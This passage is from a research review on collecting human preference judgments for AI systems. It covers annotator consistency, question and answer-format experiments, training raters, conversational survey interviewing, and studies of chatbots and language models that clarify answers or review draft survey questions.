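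*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) shows how much ties can affect agreement rates, though it compared different people's answers rather than one person's repeated answers. Human judges comparing AI-generated research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time but directly contradicted each other in only 10% of cases. In most disagreements, one judge chose a winner and the other called a tie.

Agreement rates are harder to compare across scales with different numbers of points. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then rate some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. Their overall similarity ratings were identical in 16 of 24 cases. This 67% is almost the same as in the chatbot retest, but two ratings are much less likely to match by chance on a five-point scale. The average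 change was 0.33 points, so all eight changed ratings moved by a single point. Similarity may be easier to judge than preference, though, and 24 ratings is a very small sample.

People's repeated ratings of AI outputs vary more on longer scales. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100, for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In a second dataset, of harm ratings for prompts that meant the same thing in different words, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a rephrased version. Because the wording changed between ratings, the gaps in the second dataset combine ordinary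 inconsistency with the effect of the wording.

### Noise or a changed mind

A participant who chooses patient A on Monday and patient B on Wednesday may have made a mistake on one of the days or changed their mind in between. Researchers can't tell which from two answers, but they sometimes can from a longer series. A, A, A, B, B, B suggests a change of mind, whereas A, B, A, A, B, A looks more like noise.

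Keswani and colleagues argue that instability in their study was not just random noise, because it was associated with difficulty, the number of features people weighed and how long they deliberated. The association with difficulty doesn't show this, since the noisy-choice formula predicts that random errors alone would produce it.

There is better evidence that at least some people changed how they decided. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's decisions in each session. They then checked how often two of a participant's models would pick the same patient in 10,000 random pairs, after allowing for agreement by chance. The longer the time between two sessions, the less the models agreed. The correlation was weak, at −0.12, but random errors alone would not make agreement decline over time.

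Participants drifted in different ways. Keswani and colleagues split them at the median of two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their fitted models. The 196 people with more stable answers tended to consider fewer features over time and rely more on the one they cared about most. Another 55 gave unstable answers although their models changed little, and they kept weighing many features. The remaining 153 were unstable on both measures. The weights in their models shifted from session to session, much like the preference noise in the earlier simulations.

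However, a model fitted to 60 answers is imprecise, so its weights can shift between sessions even when the person applies the same values consistently. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the size of this effect with an artificial participant who applied one fixed rule without error. Models fitted to its separate sessions agreed on 88.6% of new comparisons, compared with 79.6% for models of the same real person and 73.4% for models of two different people. More than half of the apparent drift within a person would therefore appear even if that person were perfectly consistent. Some of the rest must come from random mistakes, which the artificial participant never made.

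Changes of mind can also be improvements. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled social influence techniques in a set of texts, worked through a larger batch and then labelled the first set again. Agreement between their first and second labels averaged 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was higher for experts (0.51) than for non-experts (0.39). According to the study, perfect agreement would have ruled out any gain in competence. A questioning method that made the non-experts fully consistent would have preserved their initial mistakes.

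### Which inconsistency a better question could remove

Misreading is the error that language models could most clearly help prevent. Ghafouri and colleagues took 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange, and sorted them by likely cause. They attributed four to failures of the task. In one, the chatbot had merely repeated the user's prompt, and the same annotator scored this reply 1 once and 47 another time, probably without reading it properly either time. A question pointing out that the reply only repeated the prompt would have had a good chance of preventing the error.

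They classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, such as the widely varying scores for a polite greeting. No wording can draw out a preference that doesn't exist, and they advise discarding these answers or giving them less weight. Another 14 were constructed preferences. Specifying which aspect of the reply to judge could make these scores more consistent, but whoever wrote the question would then be deciding what the annotator's score was about. The last case was a real but unsettled opinion. The analysis included only cases with conflicting scores, so these proportions describe inconsistent answers, not ratings in general.

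Inattention may account for more than these categories suggest. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and answer unambiguous items consistently. Reversals also persisted in the kidney studies, which excluded sessions with failed checks. But those checks catch only severe inattention. In one, participants decided whether to give the kidney to a patient who would gain no years of life and was certain to reject it. Someone skimming could get that right and still overlook a feature in a close comparison. A language model that pointed out the overlooked feature might help such a person, but none of these studies tested that.

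Indifference calls for a different response. A participant who thinks two patients have equal claims can choose A one day and B the next without making a mistake, and Boerstler and colleagues note that the participant's way of deciding may be stable. A question that led this person to choose A every time would make the answers more consistent, but they would show a preference the person doesn't have. Letting people answer that the options are equal avoids this, although changing the answer format has its own effects. Boerstler and colleagues add that the outcome still matters to the patients when the participant is indifferent, so software that learns from these choices should record the indifference rather than treat the last answer as a preference.

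Reconsideration is the hardest to recognise from outside. The participants who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired by the fourth session, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A language model that reminded people of the patient's dependants and waiting time would correct a tired participant's answers, but it could also talk someone out of a considered view.

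Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. But reasons can be unreliable too, since most participants in Wu's experiment defended choices they had never made. In the kidney study, people who completed all five sessions scored the importance of each feature. These scores matched the choices least well for the people whose answers were most stable, probably because they scored many features as important but used only a few. However, when participants ranked the features instead, the rankings matched this group's choices no worse than anyone else's.

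## Experiments that vary the options and the form of the answer

Asking people the same question twice only measures how much their answers vary. To learn what would make the answers vary less, researchers have to change something about the question, such as how far apart the options are or how people reply, and compare the results. They have run many such experiments without a language model, and the results indicate which features of a question a language model would need to improve.

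### Options that people can tell apart

In theory, questions chosen by expected information gain are easier to answer than those chosen by volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues tested this on 15 people in two simulations, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket. Another 12 people watched a physical robot reach for an object among obstacles.

Participants first ranked the features that might matter to them, to encourage consistent answers. They then compared 30 pairs of movements, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each pair. After each comparison, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the choice was easy, and said whether they could tell the two movements apart.

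Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal also produced several pairs that participants couldn't tell apart, a problem that information gain avoided. This difference was statistically significant in both simulations.

In the simulations, Bıyık and colleagues' software worked out the best movement from each set of 15 answers. Participants then chose which of the two movements suited them better, and significantly favoured the one based on the information-gain questions. This test comes closer to measuring accuracy than ease ratings do, and it used people's own tastes rather than a value scale they had learned. However, it doesn't establish that participants answered the information-gain questions more accurately. The software may have learned more from those questions because they compared more informative pairs, since even a correct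 answer about two nearly identical movements reveals little.

### Adding an "about equal" answer

The participants had to pick one of the two movements even when they saw no difference. Bıyık and colleagues tested an "about equal" answer only on simulated users. They added a threshold, δ (delta), to the noisy-choice formula to represent the smallest difference in value that a person notices. If the person values option a above option b by d units, and β = 1, then

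P(choose a) = σ(d − δ)

P(choose b) = σ(−d − δ)

and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". With δ = 1, the value in their main simulations, the formula gives these results:

| Difference in value | Forced choice: right / wrong | With "about equal": right / equal / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% / 27% | 50% / 38% / 12% |
| 2 | 88% / 12% | 73% / 22% / 5% |
| 3 | 95% / 5% | 88% / 10% / 2% |

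The extra answer removes more than half of the mistakes in each row, but it also removes some correct answers. When the difference is 1, people who still name a winner are right 81% of the time instead of 73%. If half of people prefer *a* by 1 unit and half prefer *b* by 1 unit, the average answer gives slightly more information, 0.18 bits instead of 0.16.

In the simulations, the "about equal" option reduced wrong answers and made learning faster under both rules. It also fixed the worst flaw in volume removal, which was that a pair of identical movements got the highest score. When the software discarded the "about equal" answers, it learned more slowly in three of the four tasks. The answers themselves were useful because they indicated that two movements were close in value.

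The simulated users said "about equal" only for the reason the formula assumes, which is that the options were nearly equal in value. A real person might also say it to avoid a tiring comparison, or because one movement is safer and the other faster and they can't decide which matters more. Software that interpreted these answers using the formula would get the person's preferences wrong.

### Picking one item or ranking them all

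A question can also offer a longer list and ask people either to pick one item or to rank them all. *Beyond Labels* compared these forms using lists of two to eight words. In selection queries, people picked the most positive word and said whether its connotation was positive or negative. In ranking queries, they ranked all the words and marked the boundary between negative and positive. Each of the 101 participants answered 20 queries of each form, plus attention checks, and half did the rankings first.

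The average response times, in seconds, for a list of n words were

selection: 4.01 + 0.63n

ranking: −0.32 + 4.41n

People took about 6.5 seconds to pick one word from a list of four and 17.3 seconds to rank all four. With eight words, the times were about 9 and 35 seconds. A straight line fitted the relationship between list length and selection time better than Hick's law, under which each extra option adds less time than the one before. That would make sense if people read the list word by word. But list length explained only 11% of the variation in selection times and 37% of the variation in ranking times.

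A ranking takes longer but provides more information. The study simulated annotators from the spread of human ratings for each word and counted how many answers the software needed to classify words with 75% accuracy. It needed about 1,310 labels of single words (95 minutes of a person's time, based on estimated response times), 468 selections from four words (51 minutes) or 191 rankings of four words (55 minutes). With lists of four, ranking therefore required less than half as many questions as selection but saved no time. *Beyond Labels* calculates that rankings of ten words would be the most efficient form overall, although its participants never ranked more than eight.

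These savings depend on people judging each word as reliably in a long list as in a short one. The experiment measured time, not accuracy, but it included attention checks with five easy pairs of words, such as "happy" and "sad". The analysis excluded anyone who got even one wrong, which left 83 participants for selection and 63 for ranking. People may therefore make more mistakes when ranking than when selecting, even with two words. Ranking also leaves more room for mistakes, since a two-word ranking has six possible answers and a two-word selection has four.

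The study found no detectable difference in response time between early and late stages of the software's learning, after accounting for list length (p = 0.90). It compared lists from the first five queries, from around the 200th and from around the 1,000th, to test whether the questions might become harder once the obvious words were settled. These were stages in the software's learning, not in a participant's session.

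The study doesn't establish why the times were equal. Reading and sorting probably take up most of the time, and both depend mainly on the number of words. The software also chose words by information gain, so the later lists may not have been much harder. Equal times don't imply equal accuracy, because participants could spend no longer on close decisions but get them wrong more often.

### How complicated a choice can be

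Economists and health researchers also study difficult comparisons with discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between hypothetical products, treatments or journeys that differ in attributes such as price and waiting time. These experiments tend to use fairly few attributes and choices. *Stated Choice Methods in Long-Acting and Extended-Release HIV Technologies* reviewed 50 studies and found a median of five attributes. Among the studies that gave everyone a fixed number of choices, the median was 12 choices.

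Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, varied five aspects of a survey about travel times and costs:

- the number of options
- the number of attributes
- the number of levels each attribute could take
- the range of those levels
- the number of choices each person made

They allowed β, the reliability of an answer, to depend on the survey's design. If similar groups of people answer surveys with different designs, their preferences should be about the same on average. A difference in how predictable their choices are therefore probably reflects a difference in β, not in how strongly they prefer one option.

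All five aspects affected how variable people's choices were, but Caussade and colleagues found no systematic effect on willingness to pay, such as how much people would pay to save a minute of travel. Both can be true under the noisy-choice formula. Suppose the estimated weights are 0.10 for each minute and 0.50 for each dollar, so a minute is worth 20 cents. If a more complicated design halves β, both estimates halve, to 0.05 and 0.25, and a minute is still worth 20 cents.

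A complicated survey can therefore make each answer less reliable without distorting the average trade-off. Researchers who want the average can make up for the noise by asking more people. An assistant trying to learn one user's preferences can't do that, so it benefits more from a clearer question.

It is less clear how much the number of differing attributes matters. Some economists use that number to measure complexity, but people in the kidney studies gave stable answers even when every feature differed, as long as most of the differences favoured the same patient. *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* had survey respondents rate how difficult each of their choices was. Common measures of complexity only partly explained the ratings, which also depended on how similar the options were in overall value. A language model that shortened a question without changing the options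 would not remove that source of difficulty.

Leaving out attributes can also make a question worse. *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates* (2010) describes some researchers' concern that very simple designs omit things that matter to the decision. As a compromise, the survey in *Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment* covered eight attributes of diabetes drugs but showed only five in each choice. Two, about how and when patients take the drug, always appeared, and three of the other six appeared in rotation. The survey listed the missing attributes above the question, with the same value for every drug, so respondents didn't have to guess them.

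Researchers disagree about how many choices people can make before their answers get worse. *Discrete choice experiments*, a primer for communication researchers, cites some evidence that random error and dropout increase as the number approaches or exceeds 20, perhaps because of fatigue. *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, a study of Swedish beef buyers, gave each person 22 choices and defends the number by citing Hess, Hensher and Daly, who looked for fatigue in data from five studies and found none. The Swedish study also cites evidence that people learn to draw finer distinctions as they go.

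Both effects could occur in the same survey, with practice helping at first and fatigue setting in later. The primer mentions that the first few choices can also be noisier, and suggests a practice round. If so, an assistant that asks only three or four questions may be collecting answers while people are still working out how to choose.

### Displayed numbers, training and a new question

People can also give unhelpful answers because they apply a different standard from the one the software assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make the two standards match in their delivery game.

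For example, suppose each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. Route A makes three moves, collects two coins and stops six moves from the goal. Route B makes three moves, collects no coins and stops two moves from the goal. Route A has the better score so far, −1 against −3, so someone judging by that score would choose A. But if there are no more coins ahead, the best final score is 43 from A and 45 from B, so someone judging by the quality of the decisions would choose B.

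The table shows how often answers matched each standard in the untreated control group and in the group that researchers tried to steer towards that standard.

| Intervention | Standard | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed numbers | Score so far | 49% | 75% |
| Displayed numbers | Decision quality | 56% | 76% |
| Training, same game | Score so far | 54% | 76% |
| Training, same game | Decision quality | 69% | 75% |
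| Training, new game | Score so far | 60% | 86% |
| Training, new game | Decision quality | 73% | 73% |
| Reworded question | Score so far | 55% | 65% |
| Reworded question | Decision quality | 70% | 69% |

In the experiment with displayed numbers, 124 participants each compared 35 to 50 pairs of routes. One group saw each route's score so far, another saw how many points the route had lost compared with the best possible driving, and the control group saw neither. The instructions didn't tell participants to use the numbers, but the answers of those who saw them shifted clearly towards the measure they were shown. This method has little direct use outside an experiment, because calculating the numbers requires already knowing what the person values.

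Training is more practical. With ten people in each group, the researchers taught participants to calculate one of the two numbers, walked them through an example and gave them feedback on practice comparisons. Participants then compared 50 pairs without help. Training significantly increased agreement with both standards. It also seemed to reduce hesitation. The control group answered "can't tell" in 27 of 500 comparisons, while the group trained on the score so far did so in 3.

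But the trained groups also answered a different question from the control group. For example, they had to say which path had the highest score so far, while the control group had to say which path they preferred. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of practice from the effect of the wording.

In a follow-up, participants trained on the delivery game and then judged routes in a space game with different point values. Training on the score so far carried over, but training on decision quality did not. The decision-quality group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.2 in the other group. They also rated themselves worse at working out the number they had learned about. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the training tired them. They add that the control group already leaned towards decision quality, which left less room for improvement.

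The third experiment changed only the question, with nine people in each group. Compared with asking "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards the score so far, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference.

Another test added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge where the vehicle ended up, including the effect of luck, but the only significant shift was towards judging the decisions. People may not read a rewritten question as intended, whether a person or a language model rewrote it.

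All of these results come from people who understood the game well. The researchers removed 19 of 49 participants from the main training experiment and 33 of 60 from the first wording experiment, for failing a comprehension test or for preferring a route that ended in the worst outcome, hitting a sheep.

### Accuracy or conformity

If software treats every answer as a report of the score so far, it will misinterpret the answers of a person who judges by decision quality, even if that person applies their own values perfectly. Teaching them the software's standard can correct the misunderstanding, and so make their answers more accurate, without changing what they want.

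Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their training taught participants a standard and not just the point values. If participants had only learned the points better, their answers should have better fitted both standards, the score so far and decision quality. But people trained to use the score so far gave answers that fitted decision quality less well than the control group's did.

But participants didn't fully accept the standard they had learned. On a scale where 7 meant "always agreed", those trained on the score so far rated their agreement with that standard at 4.2 on average, and those trained on decision quality rated theirs at 6.3. In the space game, the ratings were 4.8 and 6.6, although only the group with the lower rating had changed how it answered. Some people in that group were probably following a rule they disagreed with, so their answers became more predictable but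 didn't describe their preferences any better.

The researchers also checked what the software learned from people's answers. It estimated the point values and used them to plan routes, which were scored with the true points. In the main training experiment, answers from people trained on decision quality led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's answers did. Answers from people trained on the score so far fitted the software's assumption much better than the control group's answers did, but led to worse driving.

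Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in the score-so-far standard. For instance, adding 2 points to every move doesn't change which of two equally long routes has the higher score, but it could make driving around forever score higher than reaching the goal. Answers can therefore closely match the assumed standard and still lack the information the software most needs.

Outside such a game, an annotator who learns that "helpful" means "factually complete" will probably give more consistent answers, but may want something else from a chatbot. It would help to ask annotators whether they accept the definition, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did, and to record where they don't.

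Software could also ask people to judge options by more than one standard. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is still a bad decision. Someone can consistently hold both views, and asking about both gives the software more information than asking about only one.

### The factors compared

Researchers could check people's answers against known values only in the delivery game. In the other experiments, they relied on ratings, response times or the variability of choices.

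| Factor | Direction of effect | Measure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing pairs by information gain | Easier to choose; fewer pairs that look the same | Ease ratings; whether people could tell options apart | Moderate: consistent across three tasks, but only 15 and 12 people |
| "About equal" answer | Fewer wrong answers; faster learning | Errors and learning speed of simulated users | Weak for real people |
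| More items to pick from | Slower, by about 0.6 seconds per item | Response time | Strong for time; accuracy untested |
| Ranking instead of picking | Slower, by about 4.4 seconds per item instead of 0.6; possibly more slips | Response time; failed attention checks | Strong for time; weak for slips |
| Later stage of the software's learning | No detectable change | Response time, adjusted for list length | Moderate for time; accuracy untested |
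| Numbers of options, attributes and levels; range of levels | Each affects variability; no systematic change in average trade-offs | Choice variance; willingness to pay | Moderate: one experiment designed for the purpose |
| More differing attributes | Little loss of stability when most differences favour one option | Repeated answers | Weak: few comparisons |
| More questions per person | Mixed: practice may help and fatigue may hurt | Error variance; dropout | Conflicting |
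| Displayed numbers | More answers match the displayed standard | Match with known point values | Strong within the game; rarely usable elsewhere |
| Training in a standard | More matches in the same game; mixed results in a new one | Match with known point values | Moderate: large shifts, but ten people per group and a changed question |
| Reworded question | Small shift towards one standard; none or an unintended one elsewhere | Match with known point values | Weak: nine or ten people per group |

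## Survey experiments in which interviewers explain the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave everyone in a group the same reworded question, which helped only sometimes. An interviewer can also work out what a particular person has misunderstood and explain it. Survey researchers have tested such explanations by asking factual questions with known answers, such as how many bathrooms a house has. These experiments are the best guide to what a language model could achieve by explaining questions, provided the questions have a definite meaning.

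### The same words or the same meaning

A government interviewer asks a woman whether she had more than one job last week. She says she babysits for different people and asks whether that is one job or several. *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) uses this exchange to introduce a long dispute about what the interviewer should do next.

In strictly standardised interviewing, an interviewer who is asked what a question means doesn't explain it. She repeats the question or says "whatever it means to you". Everyone hears the same words, so interviewers have little chance to influence the results. In conversational interviewing, she explains the question in whatever words work. For example, if a respondent babysits for several families and asks how many jobs that is, she explains that the survey counts it as one. The wording varies between respondents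 so that the question can mean the same thing to all of them.

The case for a fixed script is partly statistical. If interviewers influence answers, people who share an interviewer give answers that are more alike. *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting* gives the factor by which this increases the variance of a survey average:

1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of interviews per interviewer and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in answers that comes from the interviewers. In face-to-face surveys, ρ ranges from 0.01 to 0.12 and is usually below 0.02. But even with ρ = 0.02, the variance of the average doubles if each interviewer does 51 interviews, so the average is only as precise as one from half as many independent answers.

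The argument for letting interviewers explain questions is that people can know what every word means and still not know how to answer. *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) gives the example of a survey question about car tyre purchases. Someone who bought tyres for an ordinary sedan can answer at once, but the owner of a pick-up truck may not know whether truck tyres count, and repeating the question doesn't help.

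### Does a floor lamp count as furniture?

*How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data* describes the first of Conrad and Schober's laboratory experiments, which they published in full in 1997. Twenty-two Census Bureau interviewers telephoned people in a laboratory and asked 12 questions from government surveys about jobs, housing and purchases. The people answered on behalf of invented characters, using floor plans, receipts and short descriptions. The interviewers never saw these documents, so they couldn't give away the answers. The survey agencies' official definitions determined which answers were correct.

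Half of each person's cases were simple and half were complicated. In a simple case, the character had bought an end table, so the answer to a question about household furniture was clearly yes. The case was complicated if the character had bought a floor lamp, because the official definition of furniture excludes lamps and the answer was therefore no. Similarly, a room with a toilet and a sink counts as a half bathroom, but a room with only one of them doesn't.

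All the interviewers spent an hour learning the definitions. Half then trained to keep strictly to the script. The others trained to explain a question whenever the person asked for help or seemed to need it, and they encouraged people to ask.

| Interviewing method | Correct, simple cases | Correct, complicated cases | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | 97% | 28% | 3.41 minutes |
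| Conversational | 98% | 87% | 11.47 minutes |

Explanations raised accuracy by 59 percentage points in the complicated cases and made almost no difference in the simple ones. On average, people got about 7.5 of the 12 answers right in standardised interviews and 11.1 in conversational ones, which took eight minutes longer. Half of the cases were complicated. If only one in 20 had been, explanations would have raised overall accuracy by only about 4 points.

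Many of the questions had only two possible answers, so an accuracy of 28% suggests that people shared a misunderstanding and weren't guessing. A low β in the noisy-choice formula can't produce accuracy that poor.

Supporters of standardised interviewing worry that interviewers will mislead people. In this experiment, 7% of the interviewers' explanations contained inaccurate information, and people still answered correctly after more than half of those.

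### Explaining only on request

Unlike interviewers who must follow a script, conversational interviewers answer requests for help and offer help to people who haven't asked. Schober, Conrad and Fricker tested three intermediate methods on 66 people in *When and How Should Survey Interviewers Clarify Question Meaning?*, using the same questions and invented cases. Two groups of interviewers explained only on request, one by reading out the official definition and the other in their own words. A third group could volunteer explanations but had to read them from the definition.

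In the complicated cases, the three intermediate methods produced more accurate answers than the strict script but less accurate answers than full conversation. Their median interviews lasted between 7.43 and 7.83 minutes. Across all five methods, accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points for each extra minute, which would put the intermediate methods at roughly 55% to 60%.

Answers were more accurate when interviewers could volunteer help, because people who have misunderstood a question often don't realise it. Letting interviewers explain in their own words seemed to matter less, and was clearly better only in full conversation, where they could also volunteer help. That comparison is weaker than the others because the full-conversation interviews come from the earlier experiment, which used different interviewers.

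Explanations also have to address the right point. In 26 cases, interviewers read out only irrelevant parts of a definition, and people answered correctly in 10 of them (38%), compared with 27% when interviewers explained nothing. A language model that fluently explains the wrong point would probably help just as little.

Software can make it easier to ask for help. In *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, Conrad and Schober report an experiment in which people answered questions on a computer and could click highlighted words to see definitions. Participants often clicked if the researchers had told them the definitions were essential for accurate answers.

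A human interviewer can also notice when people are confused but don't say so. Conrad's *Conversational Interviewing* summarises a later study in which hesitantly spoken answers were less reliable, both face to face and on the telephone. Looking away while answering was another sign of trouble. A chatbot that receives only typed text gets neither signal.

### Asking people about their own homes

In the national telephone study, Conrad and Schober tested whether misunderstandings were common enough outside the laboratory to matter. They asked 227 people ten questions about their homes and recent purchases, then asked the same questions again about a week later. The first interview was standardised for everyone. The second was standardised for 118 people and conversational for the other 109.

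Because the researchers had no official records to check the answers against, they counted how many answers changed and had people list the purchases behind each "yes" to see whether those purchases fitted the official definitions.

| Measure | Standardised second interview | Conversational second interview |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed | 11.0% | 21.8% |
| Listed purchases that fitted, first interview | 56% | 58% |
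| Listed purchases that fitted, second interview | 57% | 95% |
| Median length of second interview | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |

Judging the two methods by response consistency would have favored the less accurate one. When both interviews followed the script, people repeated 89% of their answers, but more than two-fifths of the purchases they listed shouldn't have counted either time. Answers from the conversational interviews were less consistent with the first round because those interviews corrected mistakes.

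The direction of the changes supports this explanation. When people in conversational interviews switched to "yes", 90% of the purchases they added fitted the definition. When they switched to "no", only 21% of the purchases they dropped had fitted it. In the repeated standardised interviews, both figures were close to 50%.

For example, one person first said that five people lived in the house. In the second interview, the interviewer explained that people away at school didn't count, and the person changed the answer to four.

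These figures may overstate the effect of the explanations, because the conversational interviewers also warned people at the start that the survey's definitions might differ from their own, which may have made people more careful. The lists show only why people answered "yes", so they can't reveal a mistaken "no" that someone gave twice.

Conrad and Schober transcribed some of the interviews to see what prompted the explanations. People asked for help with 6 of 165 questions. Interviewers explained 143 of them, mostly when the person had shown no sign of confusion, and the answer stayed the same in 108 of those cases. Volunteering help therefore caught misunderstandings that people hadn't noticed, but it also took time on many questions that they had already understood.

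Better wording could have prevented some of the mistakes. For the question about moving expenses, 130 of the 139 errors came from people including the cost of their own travel or of moves they had made without professional movers. A few extra words would prevent both mistakes. For household furniture, however, people misunderstood 23 of the 26 parts of the definition. A question that covered all of them would be very long, and most people would need only a small part of it. An interviewer, or perhaps a language model, can explain just the part that applies.

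West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, examined the statistical objection to conversational interviewing in a national face-to-face survey. It improved the quality of answers without often or greatly increasing the similarity among answers collected by the same interviewer. Where similarity did increase slightly, the loss of precision didn't cancel out the gain in quality.

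If one language model interviews everyone, there are no other interviewers to compare it with, and it may push every answer in the same direction. Asking more people would not remove that error, and the variance formula would not reveal it.

### Chatbots that ask people to explain their answers

*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment covered here on chatbots in online surveys. Its chatbot asked people to clarify their answers, whereas the Census Bureau interviewers clarified the questions. The researchers surveyed about 1,800 people in July 2024 for NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The chatbot used a model from the GPT-3 family, which was already old by then.

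The questions covered the country's most important problem, the state of the economy, people's preferred news source and their occupation. One group answered a standard survey with no follow-up questions. In a second group, the chatbot assigned each written answer to a category and asked the person to confirm it. In the third, it asked for more detail or for a more relevant answer. For example, it might ask someone who named inflation as the main problem which aspect of inflation mattered most. The chatbot could ask at most one follow-up per question.

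On the two opinion topics, requests for more detail raised the share of specific answers by about 50 percentage points and the share of answers that gave a reason by about 35. The requests didn't make answers more relevant or complete. People also used more words, but their vocabulary didn't differ any more from everyone else's.

These gains are hard to attribute to the language model because the researchers compared an answer plus a follow-up with a single answer from people who weren't asked to elaborate. A fixed request to "say more" might have worked as well. Barari and colleagues suggest that the chatbot could generally identify answers that needed more detail, but it was hardly selective, since it sent a follow-up to at least 96% of answers on every topic.

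The follow-ups had modest drawbacks. Requests for detail doubled the average survey time from three minutes to six. People who received them found the survey slightly harder and more frustrating, and were slightly less satisfied, but each rating differed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of the two follow-up groups, 88 people dropped out, compared with 43 in the standard survey, but the paper's text and chart are inconsistent about which group this was. The ratings may also overstate how good the experience was, because people who dropped out didn't give any.

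*From Prompts to Probes* tested a language model's follow-up questions on 151 people and measured the word count and range of themes in their answers. Neither this experiment nor the NORC one could score answers against a known truth, so a longer and more detailed answer could still rest on a misunderstanding.

*Automated Survey Collection with LLM-based Conversational Agents* (2025) did use known answers, by having people take on invented personas in spoken surveys. GPT-4o worked out each answer from the transcript and was right about 98% of the time, despite speech-recognition errors. This shows that a language model can record answers accurately, but not that it can help people understand the question. Testing that would require cases such as the floor lamp, where people tend to misapply the question, and a model that knows the official definition but can't see the case.

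### Agreeing with the chatbot

Asking people to confirm a chatbot's interpretation of their answers seems a natural way to catch its mistakes. To check how well this worked, Barari and colleagues also had human coders categorise a sample of 100 answers to each question. The table shows how often respondents and coders accepted the chatbot's category.

| Question | People confirmed the category | Human coders agreed with it |
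|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 96% | 80% |
| Economy good or bad | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for view of economy | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

Barari and colleagues attribute the difference to acquiescence bias, the tendency to say "yes" regardless of the content. If the coders were right about news sources, 39 in every 100 of the chatbot's categories were wrong. People must have confirmed at least 32 of those 39, even if they also confirmed every correct category.

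The coders weren't necessarily right, since the people surveyed knew what they meant and the coders saw only their written answers. But coders chose "none of the above" for 10% to 40% of answers, depending on the question, whereas the people surveyed chose it less than 5% of the time. This suggests that many people accepted a category that was roughly right, or wanted to move on.

People may be just as ready to accept a chatbot's account of their preferences. A person who says they want a quiet neighbourhood might agree when asked, "So you'd like to live outside the city?", even if they only meant a street without a bar. Barari and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no question with a list of categories with the chatbot's suggestion marked. People can then see the alternatives, although the marked suggestion could still influence them.

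### Language models as reviewers of draft questions

Language models can also check survey questions for faults before anyone answers them. Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues (2026), in *Survey question evaluation at scale*, had GPT-4 review 118 draft questions using the QAS-99, a checklist of 27 yes-or-no decisions about problems such as vague wording, demands on memory and missing answer options. The students who had written the questions and an expert with more than 20 years' experience also reviewed them.

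| Reviewer | Problems flagged per question | Share of the expert's flags matched |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 12.1 | – |
| Students | 6.3 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 3.5 | 22% |

GPT-4 and the expert agreed on 63% of individual decisions. Both left most boxes unticked, GPT-4 more than the expert, so they would have agreed on about 54% even if each had ticked boxes at random at their own overall rate.

The expert's flags aren't a perfect standard either. On a subset of 30 questions, three experts agreed with one another on 72% of decisions on average. Roberts and colleagues note that the expert who flagged the most problems may have included some that didn't matter.

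GPT-4 was better than the students at spotting complex wording and problems with instructions. It often missed questions that asked two things at once, assumed knowledge people might not have, or left out possible answers. It also did poorly at spotting sensitive wording and questions that implied a socially acceptable answer. Implying an acceptable answer is especially serious in preference queries because it can push everyone towards the same reply, like the leading question about the fastest route.

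A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did much better on this kind of fault. On the 30-question subset, it matched 62% of the expert's flags for problems likely to bias answers, a group that also includes demands on memory and calculation. GPT-4 matched 21%, and the other two experts matched 67% on average. Sonnet also flagged more problems that the expert hadn't. The exact difference between the models is uncertain because the comparison used one prompt, one run and few questions.

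GPT-4 took less than a minute per question and the expert about 15, so a language model could quickly screen drafts before people review them. But the study didn't test whether fixing the flagged problems made answers more accurate. Question writers using a checklist also can't anticipate how each person's circumstances will fit the question. The agencies had already tested the questions used in the laboratory experiment, and people still got most of the complicated cases wrong.

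### A preference has no official definition

The interviewers could correct people about floor lamps because the agency had decided what counted as furniture for its own statistics. Someone who thinks of a lamp as furniture is mistaken only about what the agency wants to count. When an assistant asks what kind of furniture a person likes, the person's own idea of furniture matters, and the assistant has to learn it from them.

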